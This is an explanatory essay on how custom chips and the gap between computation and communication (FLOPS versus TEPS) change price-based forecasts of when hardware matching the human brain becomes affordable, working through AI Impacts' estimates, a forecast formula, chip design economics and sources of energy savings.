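# Custom chips, computation and communication: how special-purpose hardware affects forecasts of affordable human-level AI

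## The claim and the measures it rests on

Some forecasts of human-level artificial intelligence start from the price of hardware. The forecaster estimates how much processing the human brain does each second, works out what a machine of equal capacity costs, and extends the price trend to the year when such a machine costs no more than a human worker. Katja Grace (2015), of the forecasting group AI Impacts, reasoned that the brain might use simple methods, which a project that could afford enough hardware would soon imitate, or might depend on undiscovered algorithms, which no amount of hardware could replace. Most possibilities lie between these two, so she thought human-level AI was unusually likely to appear around the same time as human-level hardware, though she did not think hardware alone was enough.

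All of this depends on which hardware the prices describe. In a short passage of AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015), the group warned that the usual choice could mislead. The passage contains three claims:

1. Someone who wants to do many similar computations can have hardware designed for them, and it will compute much faster than a "generic computer".
2. Suitable hardware may also speed up communication, meaning the movement of data inside a machine, but by substantially less.
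3. AI may turn out to consist of many similar computations, so forecasts based on generic computers may give dates that are too late.

AI Impacts put no figures on any of these. It wrote of the smaller gain in communication, "We have not investigated this question." But it had just estimated the brain's capacity for communication, and it preferred that estimate to a count of arithmetic operations partly because it thought custom hardware would speed up communication less. If custom hardware can speed up communication as much as arithmetic, a forecast based on communication is open to the same error as one based on arithmetic.

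### Working on data and moving it

When someone brightens a photograph on a tablet such as the iPad 3, the processor adds a number to the value of every pixel. These additions are computation, while moving each pixel's value from memory to the processor and back is communication.

The connection is described by its bandwidth, which is the amount of data it carries per second, and its latency, which is the wait between a request for data and its arrival. Bandwidth matters more for the photograph because the pixels lie in a row, so the tablet can request long runs of them in advance and latency causes little delay. If the tablet instead follows a chain of records, each of which holds the address of the next, it cannot request the third record until the second has arrived, so it waits out the full latency at every step. Faster arithmetic would not help, and more bandwidth would help only a little.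 The same problem occurs on a larger scale in a supercomputer, where the next record may be in another cabinet.

Hardware ranges from general-purpose to custom. A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor in a laptop, can run any program. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has many small arithmetic units that apply the same instruction to many pieces of data at once. Programmers can write new software for it, but it performs well only on work that can be divided this way. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) contains blocks of logic whose connections the owner can reset after buying the chip, so the circuit itself can be tailored to one task. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) has a design that is permanently fixed when the chip is made.

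In *Domain-Specific Accelerators*, Bill Dally (2020) put the advantage of specialised hardware over a CPU at 10 to 10,000 times in performance and efficiency. The range is wide because the gain depends on the task, and Dally attributed it to better memory access as well as specialised arithmetic, so it isn't an estimate for computation alone. His account of GPUs is closer to the 2015 claim. He described them as a platform with an efficient memory and communication system that every application needs, to which designers add specialised cores, such as the tensor cores that speed up deep learning. In such a chip, the custom part does the arithmetic and the part that moves data stays general. This fits what AI Impacts expected, but it is a description of how designers divide up a chip, not a measurement. It also makes the phrase "generic computer" less clear, since a GPU with tensor cores is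 partly custom but is also a programmable product that anyone can buy.

### FLOPS and TEPS

The usual measure of computation is floating-point operations per second, or FLOPS. A floating-point operation is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers that may have a fractional part. One TFLOPS is a trillion of these operations per second. On some tasks, a machine with a very high FLOPS rating can still spend most of its time waiting for data.

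Traversed edges per second, or TEPS, is a response to that problem. It comes from the Graph 500, a ranking of computers that began in 2010. A graph in this sense is a set of points, called vertices, with links between them, called edges: people and their friendships, for instance. Richard Murphy, who led the effort, hoped that the test would "influence computer makers" to design for such data, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *New standard proposed for supercomputing*. The rules are those of Bader, Berry and colleagues (2010), in *Graph 500 Benchmarks 1 (“Search”) and 2 (“Shortest Path”)*, and a run of the search test goes like this:

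1. A generator produces a random graph. The operator chooses a scale, S, which gives 2^S vertices and 16 times as many edges. The generator then shuffles the vertex numbers and the list of edges, so that linked vertices do not lie near each other in memory.
2. The machine turns the list into whatever data structure suits it. It may not alter that structure later to help a particular search.
3. The program picks 64 starting vertices at random, each with at least one link to another vertex.
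4. From each start the machine carries out a breadth-first search. It finds all the neighbours of the starting vertex, then all the neighbours of those neighbours, and so on outwards until it has reached everything it can. For every vertex it records the "parent" from which the search arrived. Searches run one at a time, and the clock runs during each.
5. With the clock stopped, the program checks the answer: the parents must form a tree without loops, and every step in the tree must follow a real edge.
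6. The score for a search is the number of edges in the part of the graph that it covered, divided by the seconds it took. The harmonic mean, a form of average suited to rates, combines the 64 scores.

The search involves almost no arithmetic. At each edge the machine checks whether it has already visited the vertex at the other end. The answer is stored at an unpredictable place in memory, often on another processor, so the machine spends its time fetching data. The smallest official graph, at scale 26, has about 67 million vertices and a little over a billion edges, and a machine that searches it in one second scores roughly one billion TEPS, or 1 GTEPS. The iPad 3 scored 0.0304 GTEPS, so it would need about 35 seconds to search that graph if it had room to store it. Sequoia, an IBM supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, led the list in November 2014 with 23,751 GTEPS.

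A machine's TEPS score depends on more than its wiring. Bader and colleagues left the choice of search algorithm open, so better software raises the score. The score also depends on how evenly the processors share the work.

### Counting the brain in TEPS

A brain cannot run the benchmark, but it already has the form of a graph. Its neurons are the vertices and its synapses, the junctions through which one neuron signals to another, are the edges. When a neuron fires, it sends an electrical pulse, or spike, out to its synapses. AI Impacts therefore counted spikes arriving at synapses:

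brain TEPS ≈ number of synapses × average spikes per neuron per second

≈ (1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14) × (0.1 to 2)

≈ 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14

*A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace 2015) estimates that the brain performs at 18 to 640 trillion traversed edges per second (TEPS). By this measure, the brain is between one and thirty times as powerful as the supercomputer Sequoia.

Both inputs are rough estimates. For the number of synapses, AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* starts from about 1.4 × 10^14 in the neocortex, the folded outer layer that makes up some 80% of the brain's volume and uses 44% of its energy. The whole brain has about 1.3 times as many synapses as the neocortex if their number is proportional to volume, and about 2.3 times as many if it is proportional to energy use. Multiplying the neocortex figure by these two factors gives the low and high ends of the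 range.

The evidence for the firing rate is weaker still. Direct recordings overstate it, because electrodes tend to miss the neurons that stay silent, perhaps 90% of them. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* (2015) relies mainly on energy instead. It estimates that the neocortex has enough energy for about 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, which implies about 0.29 for the brain as a whole and probably less than 1.8. The paper describes its lines of reasoning as relatively weak. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report, published by Coefficient Giving, estimates 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second, a range that contains the whole of the 2015 estimate. Carlsmith used similar reasoning about firing rates, so the agreement is not fully independent, and he allowed that the true average might be nearer ten spikes per second.

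Comparing this count with a computer's score requires further assumptions, most importantly that following one edge does the same job as delivering one spike. A spike might carry more information, for example in its exact timing. One author expected this to make a difference of less than a factor of two, since doubling the number of moments at which a neuron could fire adds only one bit to the message. AI Impacts also counted only signals between neurons, not those inside them, which may make the total too low.

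The graphs also differ in shape. A vertex in the benchmark has 32 links on average and a neuron has several thousand, while the largest benchmark graphs have about twenty times as many vertices as the brain has neurons. AI Impacts argued that this should matter little, because the work of a breadth-first search depends mainly on the number of edges. The benchmark's shuffled graph is also a hard case, and a brain with many local connections should be easier to imitate. However, the brain's wiring serves only one graph, while a supercomputer with a given score can hold any graph that fits in its memory, so the brain is in that respect closer to custom hardware than to the general-purpose machines on the list.

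### What a brain cost in 2015

AI Impacts' *The cost of TEPS* derives the price of communication from the cost of the Sequoia supercomputer. The machine cost about $250 million, or $5,704 an hour over an assumed life of five years, and electricity at a cheap industrial rate added $394.50 an hour. Dividing the hourly total by Sequoia's 23,751 GTEPS gives $0.26 per GTEPS for each hour. At that rate, 18,000 to 640,000 GTEPS would cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour.

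Five supercomputers for which AI Impacts found prices cost between $0.09 and $4.75 per GTEPS-hour. Much of the spread came from machines that used only some of their processor cores in the test. After correcting for this, the highest cost was $1.13. The iPad 3, priced at $349.99, also came to $0.26 per GTEPS-hour. It would take about 780,000 iPads to match Sequoia's score, but they could not search one graph together without a fast network between them.

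The price per unit of computation was easier to find, but the amount the brain requires was hard to estimate. Grace collected estimates from the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who had studied what it would take to emulate a brain at several levels of detail. She converted these estimates to hourly costs using a rounded price of 10^-13 dollars per FLOPS-hour. The last row of the table gives the TEPS estimate for comparison.

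| Estimate | Brain's performance | Price per hour in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10^13 FLOPS | $3 |
| Kurzweil | 10^16 FLOPS | $1,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, network of spiking neurons | 10^18 FLOPS | $100,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical behaviour of each cell | 10^22 FLOPS | $1 billion |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, chemistry of each cell | 10^25 FLOPS | $1 trillion |
| AI Impacts, communication | 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS | $4,700 to $170,000 |

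AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* (2015) uses a slightly lower price for FLOPS and estimates that hardware to match a brain of 10^13.5 to 10^25 FLOPS costs between $2 an hour and $700 billion an hour. A later revision of the group's list of published estimates, AI Impacts (2015), widens the range for the brain to 10^12 to 10^28 FLOPS.

### Why communication looked like the steadier measure

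The price varies by a factor of about 36 when estimated from TEPS and by a factor of several hundred billion when estimated from FLOPS. AI Impacts attributed the difference to what can be counted in the brain. Spikes carry most of the brain's long-distance traffic, and one can estimate how many there are. But nobody knows what counts as an "operation" in the brain, because nobody knows in detail how the brain represents its computations. Custom hardware made the FLOPS estimate more doubtful, since the price of FLOPS on ordinary machines might be a poor guide to the price on a chip built for AI.

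Part of the contrast, though, comes from the level of detail each estimate assumes. The TEPS count covers only spikes between neurons, while the FLOPS estimates range from that level down to the chemistry of the cell. A machine that emulated the chemistry would have to move a great deal of data that the TEPS count ignores. Carlsmith's report allows a fairer comparison. He multiplied his count of spikes by 1 to 100 operations per spike and arrived at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPS. The communication estimate is still narrower by a factor of a hundred, which is a real advantage but a much smaller one than the 2015 prices suggest.

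A narrow estimate based on communication is useful only if communication is what limits a brain-like machine. AI Impacts thought this likely because the number of connections a computer needs grows faster than its number of processors, and programs that resemble the brain's activity tend to reach the limits of communication before other limits. By the group's estimate, the brain also spends at least 10% of its energy on sending signals, which would be unlikely to have evolved if communication were of little value. AI Impacts acknowledged that a different architecture might have a different bottleneck.

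AI Impacts' forecast also depended more on computation than TEPS itself does. The Graph 500 was too new in 2015 to show a trend in prices, so AI Impacts assumed that TEPS per dollar would grow as FLOPS per dollar had, about tenfold every four years. On that basis, it expected brain-level communication to cost $100 an hour in seven to fourteen years.

The group returned to the brain's wiring when Tegan McCaslin (2018) asked how much of an obstacle moving information would be once computation was no longer one. She found that long-range fibres make up about 20% of the total length of the brain's wiring, but warned that these lengths alone could not settle the question. AI Impacts' *Transmitting fibers in the brain*, the article behind her post, explains that long connections might be the main constraint in one brain-like machine but trivial beside the short ones in another, depending on how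 each was designed.

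## How an unexpected speedup moves a forecast date

A forecaster needs three numbers to turn a price into a date. Let C be the price-performance of today's hardware, H the price-performance at which a machine as powerful as the brain costs no more than a human worker, and R the factor by which price-performance grows each year. After T years a dollar buys C × R^T, so the machine becomes affordable when

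C × R^T = H

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

T = ln(H / C) / ln(R)

If T is negative, hardware passed that level some time ago.

AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) puts numbers into this formula. The group estimated the brain's computation at 1 to 34 × 10^16 FLOPS, using its TEPS estimate as a proxy. A person earns very roughly $100 an hour, so a machine that lasts three years can cost $2.6 million. This makes H between 0.4 and 13 × 10^10 FLOPS per dollar. Cheap hardware in 2017 gave a C of 0.3 to 30 × 10^9. For R the group used a range from 1.16 (the recent pace, roughly tenfold every sixteen years) to 1.78 (the longer-term pace, roughly tenfold every four years).

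The earliest date comes from the lowest H and the highest C, and the latest date from the reverse:

ln(0.4 × 10^10 / 30 × 10^9) / ln(1.16) ≈ −14 years

ln(13 × 10^10 / 0.3 × 10^9) / ln(1.16) ≈ 41 years

Counted from 2017, the range is 2003 to 2058. Both ends use the slow growth rate, because slower growth moves both past and future dates further from the present. If growth is instead a factor of 1.78 a year, the same inputs give about −3.5 to 10.5 years. When AI Impacts combined whole probability distributions instead of extremes, the range was −14 to 22 years, or −31 to 99 with a much wider set of estimates for the brain. It gave a 30% chance that human-level hardware already existed, 45% that it would arrive by 2040 and 25% that it would come later, but said it was not confident in these figures.

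The proxy makes it hard to add custom hardware to this forecast. The two ranges for the brain imply roughly 500 FLOPS for each TEPS. A chip that did a hundred times as much arithmetic per dollar, but moved data no faster, would raise C a hundredfold and seem to bring the date much closer. But if communication limits a brain-like machine, it would be no cheaper than before.

### What a speedup is worth in years

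Suppose custom hardware delivers s times as much per dollar as the hardware in the forecast. C becomes s × C, and the new date is

T(s) = ln(H / (s × C)) / ln(R) = T − ln(s) / ln(R)

The last term contains neither H nor C, so a forecaster whose estimate of the brain's computing power is off by a factor of a thousand can still correctly calculate how many years earlier a given speedup makes the forecast date.

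| Speedup (s) | Hardware improves tenfold every 4 years | Hardware improves tenfold every 16 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 years earlier | 16 years earlier |
| 100 | 8 years earlier | 32 years earlier |
| 1,000 | 12 years earlier | 48 years earlier |

An unexpected speedup from a custom chip moves the forecast date earlier by the time ordinary hardware would need to catch up with the chip. When ordinary hardware improves slowly, catching up takes longer, so a forecaster who overlooked the chip is wrong by more years.

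The group's 2015 forecast for communication used the faster rate and gave a wait of seven to fourteen years. If custom hardware improves communication tenfold, the wait falls to between three and ten years. With a hundredfold improvement, it falls to six years at most, and the early end of the range is in the past.

At the slower growth rate in the 2017 calculation, a hundredfold gain moves the latest date 31 years earlier, from 2058 to 2027. It also moves the earliest date to 1972, which is impossible because nobody had built the chip by then. The formula gives the date when hardware would be good enough if the custom chip were already available, so it leaves out the time needed to make the chip.

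### When the speedup itself is uncertain

If the speedup s could be anywhere between a low and a high value, the range of forecast dates widens by ln(high / low) / ln(R) years. Dally's range of 10 to 10,000, used here only to illustrate scale, spans a factor of 1,000, so it would add 12 years of uncertainty at the fast rate and 48 years at the slow one.

Adding extremes together overstates the effect, because the lowest brain estimate, the best hardware price and the largest speedup are unlikely to be right all at once. If the three are independent and R is known, their variances add:

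var(T) = [var(ln H) + var(ln C) + var(ln s)] / (ln R)²

In the 2017 inputs, H spans a factor of about 33 and C a factor of 100. If s ranges from 1 to 100 and each range covers the same number of standard deviations, the spread of dates grows by 28%, compared with 57% if the extremes are simply added. The middle of the distribution also shifts by 16 years at the slow rate, because the midpoint of 1 and 100 on a logarithmic scale is 10.

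The speedup s cannot fall below 1, because a project that would gain nothing from a custom chip can keep buying ordinary hardware. Uncertainty about s can therefore make the forecast date earlier but not later. A forecaster who leaves s out because it is hard to estimate is in effect setting it to 1, its lowest possible value.

### A single gain or a faster trend

Thompson and Spanuth (2018) describe the benefit of moving to a specialised chip as a "one-time jump" in performance in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*. Such a jump brings the forecast date forward by a fixed number of years, whereas a faster trend shortens the wait proportionally and so saves more years when the date is distant.

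Suppose hardware must improve a thousandfold and improves tenfold every 16 years. The wait is then 48 years. A hundredfold jump would cut it to 16 years, while doubling the pace to tenfold every eight years would cut it to 24. If hardware must instead improve a millionfold, the wait is 96 years at the original pace, 64 with the jump and 48 at the faster pace.

The formula for T(s) also assumes that someone keeps renewing the custom design. A chip that is never redesigned stays the same while ordinary chips improve, so after t years its advantage has shrunk to s / R^t. It brings human-level hardware only if it was good enough when it was made. In *Moonwalk*, Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues (2017) modelled custom chips for four uses on successive process nodes, the generations of manufacturing technology that engineers name by a size in nanometres (nm). In three of the four, moving an old design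 forward by one node made each unit of work only 5 to 8% more expensive than a fresh design would have. Moving the oldest designs from 250 nm to 16 nm made it between 2.1 and 6.7 times as expensive. A custom chip can thus benefit from general progress in manufacturing, but only if its owner periodically pays for a redesign.

Whether owners pay depends on demand. Xie, Davidson and colleagues write in *Extreme Datacenter Specialization for Planet-Scale Computing* that the high cost and long development of custom chips often make them a one-time investment. They give Google's chip for neural networks, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), as a counterexample. Google announced it in 2016 and followed it with new versions in May 2017 and May 2018.

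### Counting the same gain twice

A price series can already include the effect of specialisation. Until 2010, only a handful of the 500 fastest supercomputers used specialised processors. Thompson and Spanuth found that the share among new entries then rose by about three percentage points a year, and that in 2018 specialised processors for the first time added more performance to the list than general ones did. A trend fitted to those machines therefore reflects both better manufacturing and the switch to specialised chips.

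Suppose general chips improved tenfold over sixteen years, while buyers moved to specialised chips that were ten times better again. The measured gain is a hundredfold, or tenfold every eight years. Hardware now needs another thousandfold improvement. If the switch is complete and only the underlying progress continues, this will take 48 years. A forecaster who extends the measured trend will predict 24 years. If the forecaster then subtracts eight years for a further tenfold speedup from custom chips, using the same inflated rate, the prediction falls to 16 years.

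If further gains from specialisation continued at the same pace, the measured trend would be a fair guide. R would already include those gains, so the forecaster should not add them again as s. The right value of s also depends on which hardware is used to set C. Nvidia, the largest maker of GPUs, reported that a GPU trained one image-recognition network more than 35 times as fast as a CPU. A forecaster who starts from CPU prices might include that gain in s, but one who starts from GPU prices has already counted it in C.

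### When a custom chip pays for itself

Somebody has to pay for the design before the first chip exists. Call this fixed cost N, and let B be what the same computation would cost on existing machines, including electricity and the data centre. Custom hardware that is s times as cheap to run brings the bill to B / s + N. It saves money when

B × (1 − 1/s) > N

Under the "two-for-two rule" that Khazraee and colleagues recommend, a custom chip is worth designing if the computation costs at least twice as much as the design and the chip would cut the cost of the computation by at least half. At those minimums, the savings equal the design cost. In their example, a company spends $30 million a year converting video between formats and could design a chip for $10 million. If the chip cuts the annual cost by a third, to $20 million, the company breaks even within a year. If the chip cuts it by half,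 to $15 million, the company saves $5 million in the first year after paying for the design.

Once the gain s is large, its exact size hardly matters, because even at a hundredfold gain the company needs to be spending 1% more than the design cost. Khazraee and colleagues concluded that most accelerators in the research literature were good enough by a wide margin, and that the fixed cost kept companies from building them.

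They estimated that cost for a deep-learning chip at $3.3 million on the 40 nm node, $4.3 million at 28 nm and $8.6 million at 16 nm, in prices of about 2016. Much of the increase comes from the masks, the stencils for printing circuits onto silicon, which cost $1.25 million at 40 nm and $5.7 million at 16 nm. The work included 30 person-months of initial circuit design and another nine on supporting software. On these figures, the 40 nm chip is the cheapest option for a user whose GPU bill would be between $3 million and $326 million, and the 16 nm chip is worth its extra cost only above roughly $2.9 billion. A small user therefore does best with an older, cheaper and slower chip. Because the speedup s depends partly on how much someone is prepared to spend, a forecast should not assume that every project gets the speedup of the best possible chip.

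Other estimates of N are much higher. Thompson and Spanuth put it at about $80 million for a leading-edge chip in 2018 and $30 million on older technology. Electronic Design's *The Economics of ASICs* mentions reports of hundreds of millions of dollars for high-volume products such as smartphones, but calls these far from typical. The estimates differ partly because they cover different kinds of chip. Khazraee and colleagues assumed an array of identical small units, so engineers lay out one unit and repeat it. "Many similar computations" would allow this sort of design.

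Even at the high estimates, anyone planning to employ thousands of AI workers could afford to design a custom chip. At AI Impacts' threshold of $2.6 million per machine, an $80 million design costs as much as 31 machines. If the custom chip costs half as much to run, the project breaks even at about 62 machines. A $300 million design with a hundredfold gain breaks even at fewer than 120.

### Which uses get chips of their own

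Thompson and Spanuth were interested in a buyer who can choose between one custom chip and a series of ordinary ones, each better than the last. They assumed a design cost of $30 million, a manufacturing cost of $50 per chip, and a new ordinary chip every four years. If Y is the number of years of ordinary chips that one custom chip's price would buy, the custom chip is the better choice when

s ≥ (R^Y − 1) / (Y × ln R), where Y = 2 × (1 + $30 million / ($50 × number of chips made))

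Making more chips spreads the design cost, which lowers Y and therefore the speedup required. The paper calculates the required speedup for two rates of progress in ordinary processors, 48% a year for 2000 to 2004 and 8% a year for 2008 to 2013.

| Speedup of the custom chip | Minimum number of chips at 48% a year | Minimum number of chips at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 167,000 | 27,000 |
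| 2 | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

So the slowdown that makes a missed speedup move the forecast by more years also makes it more likely that someone will build the chip. The direction of this effect is convincing, but the thresholds are not. At 15,000 chips, Y comes to 82 years, far longer than anyone keeps a processor. A buyer whose work can be divided among many machines would compare one custom chip with however many ordinary chips the same money buys today. On that comparison, with the same cost assumptions, a chip that is a hundred times faster would break even at about 3,000 units.

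Besides high volume, a custom chip needs a calculation that stays the same long enough to repay the cost of the design, since a chip for last year's algorithm may be of no use for this year's. Users also have to know in advance that they want the chip. Thompson and Spanuth interviewed companies that were very unsure whether a redesign would work at all, and they noted that researchers had tried deep learning on GPUs already made for graphics. They put the added cost of rewriting software at $11 a line, or about $1 million for a program of 100,000 lines.

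Deep learning met these conditions early. Google calculated in 2013 that three minutes of voice search per user per day would require it to double its data centres, and it built the TPU instead. Climate modellers could also benefit from special hardware, but there are too few of them to pay for it. Databases have more than enough users, yet one expert told Thompson and Spanuth that no specialised chip for transactional databases was in wide use, because the transactions arrive unpredictably and are hard to process in parallel. This is relevant to the 2015 claim because the Graph 500 also tests unpredictable access to data. If brain-like computation resembles transactional databases, large demand may not be enough to produce a chip with a large s.

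Thompson and Spanuth expected the split to reinforce itself. As large users leave for specialised chips, makers of general processors have less revenue to pay for the next generation, so general processors improve more slowly and more users leave. This would lower R and make the date later still in a forecast based on generic computers, but it might barely affect a project with its own chips. The slowdown is well documented, but the feedback is harder to establish because they also blame physical limits on shrinking transistors, which would have slowed progress in general processors even if every customer had stayed.

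### How long the chip takes to arrive

Google needed 15 months to develop the first TPU from scratch. Simple chips can be quicker. ASICMINER, which made Bitcoin mining hardware, began in July 2012 and had chips running by the following February, according to Xie and colleagues. Its rival Butterfly Labs took orders in June 2012 for delivery that November but needed almost another year to clear the backlog, largely because its chip used four to eight times as much power as expected and it had to change every product.

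These delays put a floor under the date. If designers settle on an algorithm in year A and the chip takes L years, affordable hardware arrives at the later of

T − ln(s) / ln(R) and A + L

With L at one or two years, the floor rarely matters when the algorithm is already known, because a hundredfold speedup is worth 8 to 32 years. AI tools that sped up chip design could bring the date forward by at most the time they cut from L. They would have more effect on small users by reducing N, which would let those users afford chips that only large companies can pay for now.

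A is harder to estimate. Deep learning already relied on a stable set of repeated calculations when Google designed a chip for it. If human-level AI depends on an algorithm not yet discovered, its first versions will have to run on hardware built for other purposes, and any speedup from a custom chip will come a year or two after the discovery.

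## Why a fixed circuit computes faster than a programmable one

A general-purpose processor uses most of its energy handling instructions and very little doing arithmetic. A fixed circuit has no instructions to handle, so its designers can use that energy and chip area for more arithmetic.

Heat limits how fast a chip can compute, so the energy each operation uses affects speed. A chip's power is the energy per operation multiplied by the number of operations per second. When cooling is the limit, a chip that uses a tenth of the energy per operation can do ten times as many operations per second. Heat was less of a constraint when smaller transistors also ran at lower voltages, which kept power per unit of chip area constant from one generation to the next. Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, a talk about Google's TPU, dates the end of that trend to around 2004.

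### The cost of one addition

Suppose a program adds two numbers that are already in registers, the small storage slots beside the arithmetic units. A modern processor goes through these steps:

1. **Fetch.** It reads the instruction from a small memory nearby. After a branch, where the next instruction depends on a result, it predicts which way the program will go and fetches from there.
2. **Decode.** Circuits turn the bits of the instruction into control signals for the right operation and registers.
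3. **Schedule.** The processor holds many instructions at once and starts each when its inputs are ready, so it must keep track of which ones are waiting for which results.
4. **Read** the two numbers from the registers.
5. **Add** them.
6. **Write back** the sum, and discard it if an earlier prediction turns out to be wrong.

The best-known figures for the energy this takes come from Horowitz (2014), *Computing's Energy Problem (and what we can do about it)*, and describe 45 nm chips. The table below gives them in picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule). The rows for registers and control come from a later version that was still in use in January 2026.

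| Operation | Energy (pJ) |
|---|---|
| Add two 8-bit integers | 0.03 |
| Add two 32-bit integers | 0.1 |
| Multiply two 16-bit floating-point numbers | 1.1 |
| Multiply two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 3.7 |
| Access the registers | 6 |
| Control one instruction | 20 to 40 |

One register access and the lowest-energy control together use 26 pJ, which is 260 times the energy of a 32-bit addition but only seven times that of a 32-bit multiplication. *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware* (Dally, 2023) gives a more extreme example from the 28 nm generation. An instruction on the ARM A-15, a processor for mobile devices, uses about 250 pJ, nearly 8,000 times the 0.032 pJ used by a 16-bit addition.

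Other measurements give a much smaller overhead. *Democratizing Domain-Specific Computing* (Chi, Qiao and colleagues, 2022) cites a figure of 64% of energy use for a typical processor that schedules instructions out of order. Removing that overhead would make a chip only 2.8 times as efficient. The two figures probably differ because Dally counts everything except the adder as overhead and chose one of the operations that use the least energy, while the lower figure seems to be based on counting larger parts of the processor as useful. A forecaster who took s from an estimate of overhead could therefore get about 3 or 8,000, depending on the estimate.

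The absolute numbers also go out of date. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) puts the energy of a 16-bit floating-point operation at about 0.15 pJ, roughly a seventh of Horowitz's figure for a 16-bit multiplication.

### Merging operations and running them in parallel

Removing instructions helps most when a single circuit can replace a long series of them. Darwin, a chip design by Yatish Turakhia, Gill Bejerano and Dally, uses such a circuit to compare DNA sequences. To line up two sequences, a program fills in a grid of scores. Each score depends on the scores to its left, above it and diagonally above it, and on whether the two letters at that position match.

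An Intel Xeon processor takes 37 clock cycles and 81,000 pJ to compute each score, using about 35 arithmetic and logical operations and 15 memory operations. Darwin's circuit feeds the output of each adder straight into the next comparison, so intermediate results never return to a register, and it computes the score in one cycle using 3.1 pJ. That is 26,000 times less energy, even though Darwin's figure is for 40 nm technology and the Xeon is a 14 nm chip. The arithmetic uses only 0.3 pJ of the 3.1 pJ, and storing a 4-bit record of the result uses the rest.

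Merging the operations makes each score only 37 times as fast. The larger gain comes from the number of circuits that the saved energy and area make room for. Scores on the same diagonal of the grid do not depend on one another, so 64 circuits can work along a diagonal together, and Darwin has 64 such groups, each working on a separate pair of sequences. Some circuits wait at the corners of the grid, but on average they are busy 98.5% of the time. The 4,096 circuits therefore do the work of 4,034, and the two gains multiply:

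37 × 4,034 ≈ 150,000

This number is the advantage, in clock cycles, of the whole of Darwin over a program that handles one score at a time. The advantage in seconds is smaller if Darwin's clock is slower than the CPU's. A CPU with eight cores that each process eight numbers at once could, at best, run the program 64 times faster, which would reduce the advantage to about 2,300.

Parallel circuits can also save energy by running slowly. The energy to switch a circuit is

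E = ½CV²

where C is here the capacitance, the amount of charge the circuit stores per volt, and V is the voltage. Dally notes that a chip at 0.5 volts uses half the energy of one at 0.7 volts and a quarter of the energy of one at 1 volt. But lower voltage makes transistors slower. He describes a test chip that runs at 1,760 MHz at its highest voltage, 1.05 volts, and at 152 MHz at its lowest, 0.46 volts. By the formula, the low setting saves a factor of five in energy, but an owner would need nearly twelve times as many chips to do the same work in the same time. The design that uses the least energy is therefore not the one that does the most computation per dollar.

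Darwin's 4,096 units together write almost 2 terabytes of data per second, about five times what a typical accelerator could send to memory outside the chip, so each unit has its own small memory. This works because each unit needs only its own records. Many other algorithms are harder to split into independent parts.

### Spreading the cost of an instruction

A programmable chip can get part of the same benefit if each instruction does more. Dally estimates that a GPU in 45 nm technology uses about 30 pJ on every instruction before doing any arithmetic. The more arithmetic the instruction then does, the smaller this overhead is as a share of the total energy.

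| One GPU instruction | Arithmetic (pJ) | Overhead as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply two 16-bit numbers and add a third | 1.5 | 95% |
| Multiply four pairs of 16-bit numbers and add the results | 6 | 83% |
| Multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of 16-bit numbers | 110 | 21% |
| Multiply two 8 × 8 matrices of 8-bit integers | 160 | 16% |

A fully custom chip that removed all the overhead would do 21 times as much work per joule as a GPU with only the simplest of these instructions, but only 27% more than a GPU with the 16-bit matrix instruction. In a forecast that starts from GPU prices, C therefore already includes most of the speedup from removing overhead.

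Google's first TPU goes further, with five main instructions and no branches, according to *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*. An average instruction takes more than ten cycles. The chip's core is a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers called a systolic array. Numbers enter at the edges and pass from one multiplier to the next each cycle, so one read from memory can supply a whole row of multiplications. Jouppi says this design reuses each piece of data more than 100 times and cuts the overhead per operation more than tenfold.

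A specialized chip can use much less of its area for control circuits. They take up about 30% of a core in one of Intel's Skylake processors, but 2% of Google's second TPU. The share used for arithmetic rises only from 21% to 39%, so most of the TPU's extra multipliers fit because each one is small and simple.

### Smaller numbers

Multipliers shrink quickly when the numbers they handle get shorter. Long multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so two n-bit numbers produce n × n one-bit products, which the circuit then adds up. Halving the width of both numbers cuts the number of products to a quarter. An adder handles each digit once, so its size falls only in proportion to the width.

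| Number format | Bits that the circuit multiplies | One-bit products | Energy at 45 nm (pJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 24 | 576 | 3.7 |
| 16-bit floating point | 11 | 121 | 1.1 |
| 8-bit integer | 8 | 64 | about 0.2 |

Energy does not follow the square rule exactly, because floating-point circuits also have to add exponents and round the result. Integer circuits do neither, so the last step in the table cuts energy by a factor of six even though the number of products only halves. Energy falls about twentyfold from the top of the table to the bottom.

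An algorithm can use lower-precision arithmetic only if it tolerates the resulting errors. Google's software already stored many 32-bit numbers in 16 bits by cutting off the last digits, so Jouppi's team could build smaller multipliers for the shortened format, called BF16, and still get the same results. Cutting off those digits would ruin a calculation that needs them.

The accuracy of low-precision arithmetic also depends on how the numbers are scaled, as Dally's test chip shows. The chip could run BERT, an early language model, with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. On a reading test where the model scored 87.5% at full precision, 8-bit numbers lowered the score by 0.7 percentage points and plain 4-bit numbers lowered it by 80. When the engineers gave every group of 64 numbers its own scale factor, the 4-bit version also lost only 0.7 points. Its peak efficiency was about 2.4 times that of the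 8-bit version. This is less than the factor of four that the square rule suggests, because the multipliers are only part of the chip.

### Why the product is hard to forecast

The sources of speedup multiply, so several modest gains can make a very large one. Suppose that merging operations makes a chip 4 times as productive per dollar, sharing each instruction among many operations 8 times, lower precision 3 times, and keeping more circuits busy from local memory 5 times:

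s = 4 × 8 × 3 × 5 = 480

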